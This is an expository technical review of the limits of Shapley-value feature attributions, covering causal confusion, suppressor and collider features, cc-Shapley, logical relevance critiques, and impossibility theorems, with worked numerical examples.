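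Sometimes the analyst cannot choose between explaining the model and explaining the data. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) covers cases where she has a table of data and the model's predictions but cannot query the model. Many functions can match those predictions and still differ on combinations of values that are not in the table. Marginal attributions depend on these differences, so the table alone cannot determine them, and ExplainerPFN is meant only to produce explanations that are true to the data.

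The evidence so far favours neither marginal nor conditional attributions for helping people make better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* had 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, make 3,735 case reviews with one of eight kinds of Shapley explanation or with none. No kind reliably improved their accuracy. Conditional attributions call for caution because they raised the odds of reporting higher confidence by 58% without reliably improving accuracy. The increase for marginal attributions was 11% and not statistically significant. However, the conditional attributions were also estimated less accurately, as the fast approximation that produced them found the correct top feature only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for the marginal ones. The study left out causal Shapley values because they need assumptions that rarely suit fast production systems.

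### Causes of a prediction and causes in the world

The causal argument for the marginal rule is about the model's output, not the outcome that the model predicts, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that doctors give a drug to all severely ill patients and to nobody else. The drug cuts these patients' risk of death from 40% to 30%, and everybody else has a risk of 5%. A model whose only input is whether a patient received the drug will correctly predict 30% for treated patients and 5% for the others.

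If half of the patients are severely ill, the average prediction is 17.5%, and the drug gets an attribution of +12.5 percentage points for a treated patient. The marginal and conditional rules give the same attribution because the model has only one feature. Causal Shapley values also give it, because they too explain the model's prediction. The drug lowers the risk of each patient who takes it by 10 percentage points, but its attribution is positive because the model uses treatment as a proxy for severe illness.

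In the loan experiment, too, an applicant who changes the features with the largest marginal attributions will lower her predicted risk of default but may be no more likely to repay. In the gene experiment, Chen, Janizek and colleagues could call 40 genes causal only because they had simulated the response. Sarpong and Commey note that attributions have a causal meaning only under assumptions about how the data arose, which studies rarely state and which hold even less often. To find out whether the drug saves lives, a hospital would need a randomised trial or data on comparable patients who did not receive it.

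## What an exact Shapley value does not tell about a feature

When an analyst has chosen a value function v and computed v(S) exactly for all 2^d coalitions S, a feature's attribution has no estimation error. It is the average change in v when that feature joins, over all orderings of the features. Analysts usually want to know other things, and an exact attribution can mislead them about whether the feature is related to the outcome in the world, whether the decision depended on it, and what would happen if its value changed.

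*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes the broadest case against the method. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional rules a catch-22. The marginal rule almost unavoidably queries the model on unrealistic inputs if the table has an engineered column such as x3 = x1·x2. Under the conditional rule, two fairness audits of the same function can disagree because only one counts an exact copy of a sensitive feature as a separate player. Frye and colleagues' asymmetric values can avoid this disagreement, but Kumar and colleagues object that the attributions then depend heavily on how much causal knowledge the analyst has.

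### Equal shares of a joint effect

Kumar and colleagues also object to the linearity axiom, whichever value function the analyst uses. Let f = x1·x2, with independent features that both have mean 0, and take the row (10, 0.1). The prediction is 1. If either feature is absent, the expected prediction is 0, so each feature gets a Shapley value of 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to x2 doubles the prediction, while adding 0.1 to x1 raises it only to 1.01. For any product of d independent features with mean 0, each feature gets f(x)/d, whatever the features' values.

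Without the linearity axiom, other rules would also satisfy the remaining axioms, including one that gives nothing to dummy players and divides the total equally among the rest. For f = x1 + 5·x2 at (1, 1), with a baseline of zeros, that rule gives (3, 3), while the Shapley value gives (1, 5). Linearity therefore makes attributions follow the coefficients of an additive model. But the axiom concerns sums of games, and Kumar and colleagues consider it a poor guide to models that are not sums. They think Shapley values are as uninformative about a product as the equal split is about a linear model.

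Splitting the product equally is still defensible. Neither factor changes the expected prediction on its own, and v would be the same if the values 10 and 0.1 were swapped, so v gives no reason to favour either feature. The objection applies to reading 0.5 as a measure of how sensitive the prediction is to each feature. Reporting the joint effect of 1 as an interaction avoids suggesting that each feature contributed 0.5 by itself.

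### Why this prediction and not another

People tend to explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. Attributions contrast a prediction with the average prediction, which may be an outcome nobody expects. If a model returns 1 for a quarter of applicants and 0 for the rest, the average is 0.25, but no applicant gets that score. Merrick and Taly choose the background to match the question, as when they compare a rejected borrower with accepted ones.

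Another difficulty remains even with a better background, because each attribution still averages over many coalitions, each with its own contrast. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a beetle species that grows long wings if it is kept at certain temperatures and has at least one of two mutations. When a beetle has both mutations, people prefer to explain its long wings by the temperature, which was necessary, whereas only one of the mutations was needed. Kumar and colleagues consider this preference incompatible with dividing the credit additively.

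The exact values partly answer the objection. With a baseline where all three conditions are absent, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, so the necessary condition ranks first. But the analyst cannot tell from a mutation's share of 1/6 that removing it alone would have changed nothing.

Attributions are also an unreliable guide to improving a score. Kumar and colleagues take the model f = 2 − (x − 1)², where x is standard normal. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2. The average score is 0, so x, the only feature, has an attribution of +2. She might try to raise x because it is above average and its attribution is positive, but her score would fall to 1 at x = 2.

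Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood the output of the SHAP library but still used it to judge whether a model was ready for deployment. Kumar and colleagues advise against Shapley explanations except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation.

### A feature unrelated to the outcome

A feature can receive credit even if it is independent of the outcome. Suppose the outcome is a signal that nobody can measure directly. Feature 1 records the signal plus noise, and feature 2 records only the same noise. The signal and noise are independent standard normal variables. The predictor f = x1 − x2 recovers the outcome exactly.

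At the row (1, 1), the noise is 1 and the signal is 0, so the prediction equals its average, 0. The marginal attributions are (1, −1). For the conditional ones, knowing x1 = 1 raises the expected signal to 0.5, because half of the variance in x1 comes from the signal. Knowing x2 = 1 leaves it at 0, and knowing both also gives 0. Hence

φ₁ = ½ × (0.5 − 0) + ½ × (0 − 0) = 0.25

φ₂ = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (0 − 0.5) = −0.25

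Both rules correctly show that the model uses feature 2. With both features, the model's mean squared error is 0, while the best prediction from feature 1 alone, x1/2, has an error of 0.5. But x2 by itself carries no information about the outcome, so a scientist would be wrong to conclude from the negative attribution that high values of x2 go with low outcomes. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor, because it helps the model by removing noise from another feature.

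*cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who tests for diabetes by measuring a patient's blood glucose after breakfast. In the paper's simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, which adds 40 to the glucose reading, and each gram of carbohydrate eaten adds 0.4. Breakfast does not affect whether a patient has diabetes. Yet for a reading of 140, the probability of diabetes is 93% if the patient ate 60 grams of carbohydrate and 2% if she ate 100 grams, because the larger breakfast explains the high reading. The Shapley values for carbohydrate are therefore negative when intake is high, and a careless reader might infer that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

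In a causal graph, glucose is a collider on the path between breakfast and diabetes because both affect it. Breakfast and diabetes are independent, but they become dependent once the analyst knows the glucose level. The conditional rule treats glucose as known whenever it adds breakfast to a coalition that already contains glucose.

### Using causal knowledge to remove suppressor credit

Assessing each feature alone would remove the credit given to suppressor features, but it would also miss genuine interactions. For example, if the outcome is 1 only when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads, neither coin alone helps predict it, but both together determine it. Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two coin flips, but their example does not quite work because knowing one flip already changes the expected product.

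Their proposal keeps the other features but treats them as if somebody had set their values from outside. For an outcome Y, the cc-Shapley value is

φᵢ = Σ over all S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × { E[ Y | xᵢ, do(x_S) ] − E[ Y | do(x_S) ] }

Observing a high glucose level gives evidence of diabetes, but setting the level by intervention does not, because intervening cuts the link between glucose and its causes. After the intervention, learning about breakfast adds no information about diabetes. Martin and Haufe prove that a feature gets a value of zero if the causal graph implies that it is independent of the outcome.

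In the signal-and-noise example, the three methods give these attributions at (1, 1):

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The cc-Shapley values violate efficiency: they do not add up to the prediction minus the average, which is 0. This happens because the formula treats the feature of interest differently from the features in S, so no single value function v(S) describes the game.

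Martin and Haufe tested the method in four settings:

- In the breakfast example, carbohydrate got no credit and glucose kept its positive association with diabetes.
- In a second diabetes simulation, ordinary Shapley values made a high body mass index look protective, although it raised the risk. The cc-Shapley values had the correct sign.
- In 3,000 random linear systems with eight features each, Martin and Haufe examined how adding one feature as context changed the coefficient of another. When the context feature was mainly a collider, conditioning on it usually changed the coefficient substantially, while intervening on it did not.
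- In real data on eight proteins, they predicted the level of one called PKA. Another protein, PKC, had a slight positive association with it when considered alone. Its ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, and its cc-Shapley values remained slightly positive.

The causes in the simulations are known, so the simulations show that the method corrects the error it targets. The protein result is weaker evidence because it is compared with each protein's individual association, which can also be misleading when proteins interact.

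Earlier causal methods do not solve the breakfast problem. Heskes and colleagues' causal Shapley values explain the model's output, which breakfast affects, so they still give carbohydrate negative credit at high intakes. Another method, do-Shapley, gives both carbohydrate and glucose zero credit because neither causes diabetes, so it discards glucose, the useful measurement.

The correction requires a causal graph without unmeasured common causes. Martin and Haufe's version also requires fitting two models for each feature and coalition, which is up to 2,048 fits for eight features. The correction also changes what the values explain. The diabetes model uses breakfast even though breakfast's cc-Shapley value is zero, so an auditor should not rely on that value to find out whether the model uses it.

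### Features that cannot change the decision

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) argued in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that exact Shapley values can rank features with no bearing on a decision above features that determine it. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) gave a simpler version of the argument, which rests on a logical definition of relevance, in *Explainability is NOT a Game*.

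A set of features is sufficient for a decision if fixing them at their values in the explained row guarantees the decision, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if removing any one feature breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

In one example, a classifier with four yes-or-no features returns 1 only if x1 = 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1. The row to explain is (0, 0, 0, 0), and the decision is 0. Fixing x2, x3 and x4 at 0 guarantees this decision, and no other minimal set of features does. Feature 1 is irrelevant because it isn't in that set. If all 16 rows are equally likely, the exact Shapley values are 0.172 for feature 1 and −0.120 for each of the others, so the irrelevant feature has the largest attribution in absolute value.

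The marginal and conditional rules agree here because the features are independent. Feature 1 gets a positive attribution because the output can be 1 only when x1 = 0. Learning that x1 = 0 doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, and learning the other three values then lowers it to 0. Yet feature 1 plays no part in fixing the decision at 0 or in changing it to 1. From this row, switching any one of x2, x3 and x4 changes the decision, and no minimal change involves x1. Marques-Silva and Huang therefore reject the defence that the signs make sense because feature 1 pushed towards 1 and the decision was 0.

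They then checked every non-constant Boolean function of four features at each of its 16 rows. The last column below divides their counts by the number of function-and-row pairs, about 1.05 million:

| What happens | Functions where it happens for at least one row | Share of all predictions |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature gets a non-zero attribution | 99.7% | 75% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10% |
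| A relevant feature gets exactly zero | 11.9% | 4% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks all the others | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The wrong order is thus much rarer for a single prediction than the share of functions suggests. The count also weights every Boolean function equally, although few of them resemble a model trained on data. But the problem also occurs with more than four features. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows how to build larger classifiers from any non-constant Boolean function so that an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero attribution and a relevant one gets zero.

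Regression models have the same problem. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives the example of a tree with two yes-or-no features. The tree returns 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it returns −0.5 if x2 = 0 and 1.5 if x2 = 1. At the row (1, 1), fixing x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so only feature 1 is relevant. Yet feature 2 gets an attribution of 0.25 and feature 1 gets 0, because adding feature 1 first raises v by 0.25 and adding it second lowers v by 0.25.

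Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, generalise this example. If the two outputs for x1 = 0 are 1 − 6α and 1 + 2α, the attributions are (0, α). Increasing α can make the irrelevant feature's attribution arbitrarily large without changing any output for x1 = 1.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that people have promoted Shapley values with claims too strong to be defended by saying that relevance and attribution measure different things. One such claim is Štrumbelj and Kononenko's statement that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets zero. This is true if "no influence" means that the feature never changes v, but not if it means that the feature is irrelevant to the decision for this row. In the four-feature classifier, x1 has no effect when the other features are all 0, but it decides the output when exactly one of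 them is 1, and the Shapley value averages over both situations. The logical definition is more suitable for a reader who wants to know what secured this particular decision.

### A value function for decisions

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function and keep the Shapley formula. They propose

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise

The four-feature classifier then has attributions (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the regression tree has (1, 0). Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature gets zero under this rule if and only if it is irrelevant.

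Attributions with this guarantee add up to 1 instead of the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and none can be negative, so they do not show which features pushed the output up or down. For a model that returns a probability, the analyst also has to decide how large a change counts as a different result. The guarantee must hold for every combination of values, including combinations that never occur, so one strange output for such a combination can make a feature relevant. Létoffé and colleagues prove that these attributions are NP-hard to compute even for a class of Boolean circuits whose ordinary Shapley values take only polynomial time.

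*The Explanation Game – Rekindled* describes a prototype called nuSHAP, which replaces the guarantee over all rows with a check on a sample. It treats a set of features S as sufficient if every sampled row that matches the explained row on S has the same prediction, and it estimates the attributions by permutation sampling. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé gave nuSHAP the same rows that the SHAP library had queried and compared the two feature rankings for 50 predictions from each of ten tabular data sets. They measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 1, giving most weight to the top-ranked features. Average agreement ranged from 0.05 on an insurance data set with 85 features to 0.84 on the iris data set, which has four.

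They take the disagreement as evidence that SHAP's rankings are misleading. The disagreement shows that the choice of value function matters in practice, but two methods that measure different things can disagree without either being wrong. The SHAP library also used sampling estimators for the wider tables, so estimation error may account for part of the difference.

### What attributions imply about nearby rows

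Even when attributions are exact, a positive attribution does not guarantee that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero attribution does not guarantee that changing the feature would have no effect. Many readers make these inferences, which *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves are unsafe.

An exact Shapley value does not show whether raising a feature slightly would increase or decrease the model's output. Suppose a model has one feature, the explained row has x = 0, and the only background row has x = 3. The attribution is then f(0) − f(3). If one model follows f(x) = x near 0, another follows f(x) = −x, and both return −1 at x = 3, both attributions are 1. Yet raising x slightly from 0 would increase the first model's output and decrease the second's. Changing either model's output at x = 3 can produce any other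 attribution without affecting the model near 0.

The general theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is another name for efficiency, and means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Marginal Shapley values have both properties, but conditional ones lack linearity when features are correlated, because a feature that the model ignores can still get credit.

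The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around its value in the explained row, and some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that follow either candidate behaviour inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size with ReLU units, which compute piecewise linear functions, meet this condition.

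Suppose the analyst uses an attribution to decide which of two behaviours the model has near the row, such as rising or falling. For any decision rule, take the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and the same for the second. By the theorem, these two probabilities add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The proof generalises the one-feature example. For any behaviour near the row and any attribution, some model combines the two, because its outputs far from the row can be chosen to produce that attribution.

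This result describes the worst case, which trained models may not reach. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also average over simple models f = a·xⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the explained row is at x = 1. If x averages 0 over the background and xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1, the attribution and the slope have opposite signs in a quarter to a half of the models. With n = 2 and an average x² of 0.75, the share is 31%.

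They also trained ten small neural networks on each of five tabular data sets and tested two uses of attributions on 20 rows. One was to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output on average, within 10% of the feature's range. The other was to detect features to which the output was especially sensitive. KernelSHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and the gradient, which measures the slope at the row itself, sometimes did much better, but they also often failed.

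The test of direction put KernelSHAP at a disadvantage because it used only the sign and size of the attribution. In a linear model, the attribution is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), so an applicant with a below-average income gets a negative attribution for income even if more income would raise her score. An analyst who knows that the model is linear can divide the attribution by xᵢ − μᵢ to recover the slope exactly, but the same division is not guaranteed to recover the slope of a neural network.

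Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then querying the model about it. To learn how one applicant's score depends on income, the analyst can keep the rest of the row fixed and try 20 different incomes. They found the correct answers in their experiments this way. By comparison, their KernelSHAP settings of 500 coalitions and 100 background rows allow up to 50,000 queries for one row. Direct search needs many more queries when many features change together. For ten features and a model whose output cannot change faster than its inputs, they calculate that about 20,000 queries give a 90% chance of detecting a 1% change in output when the features can move by 5%.
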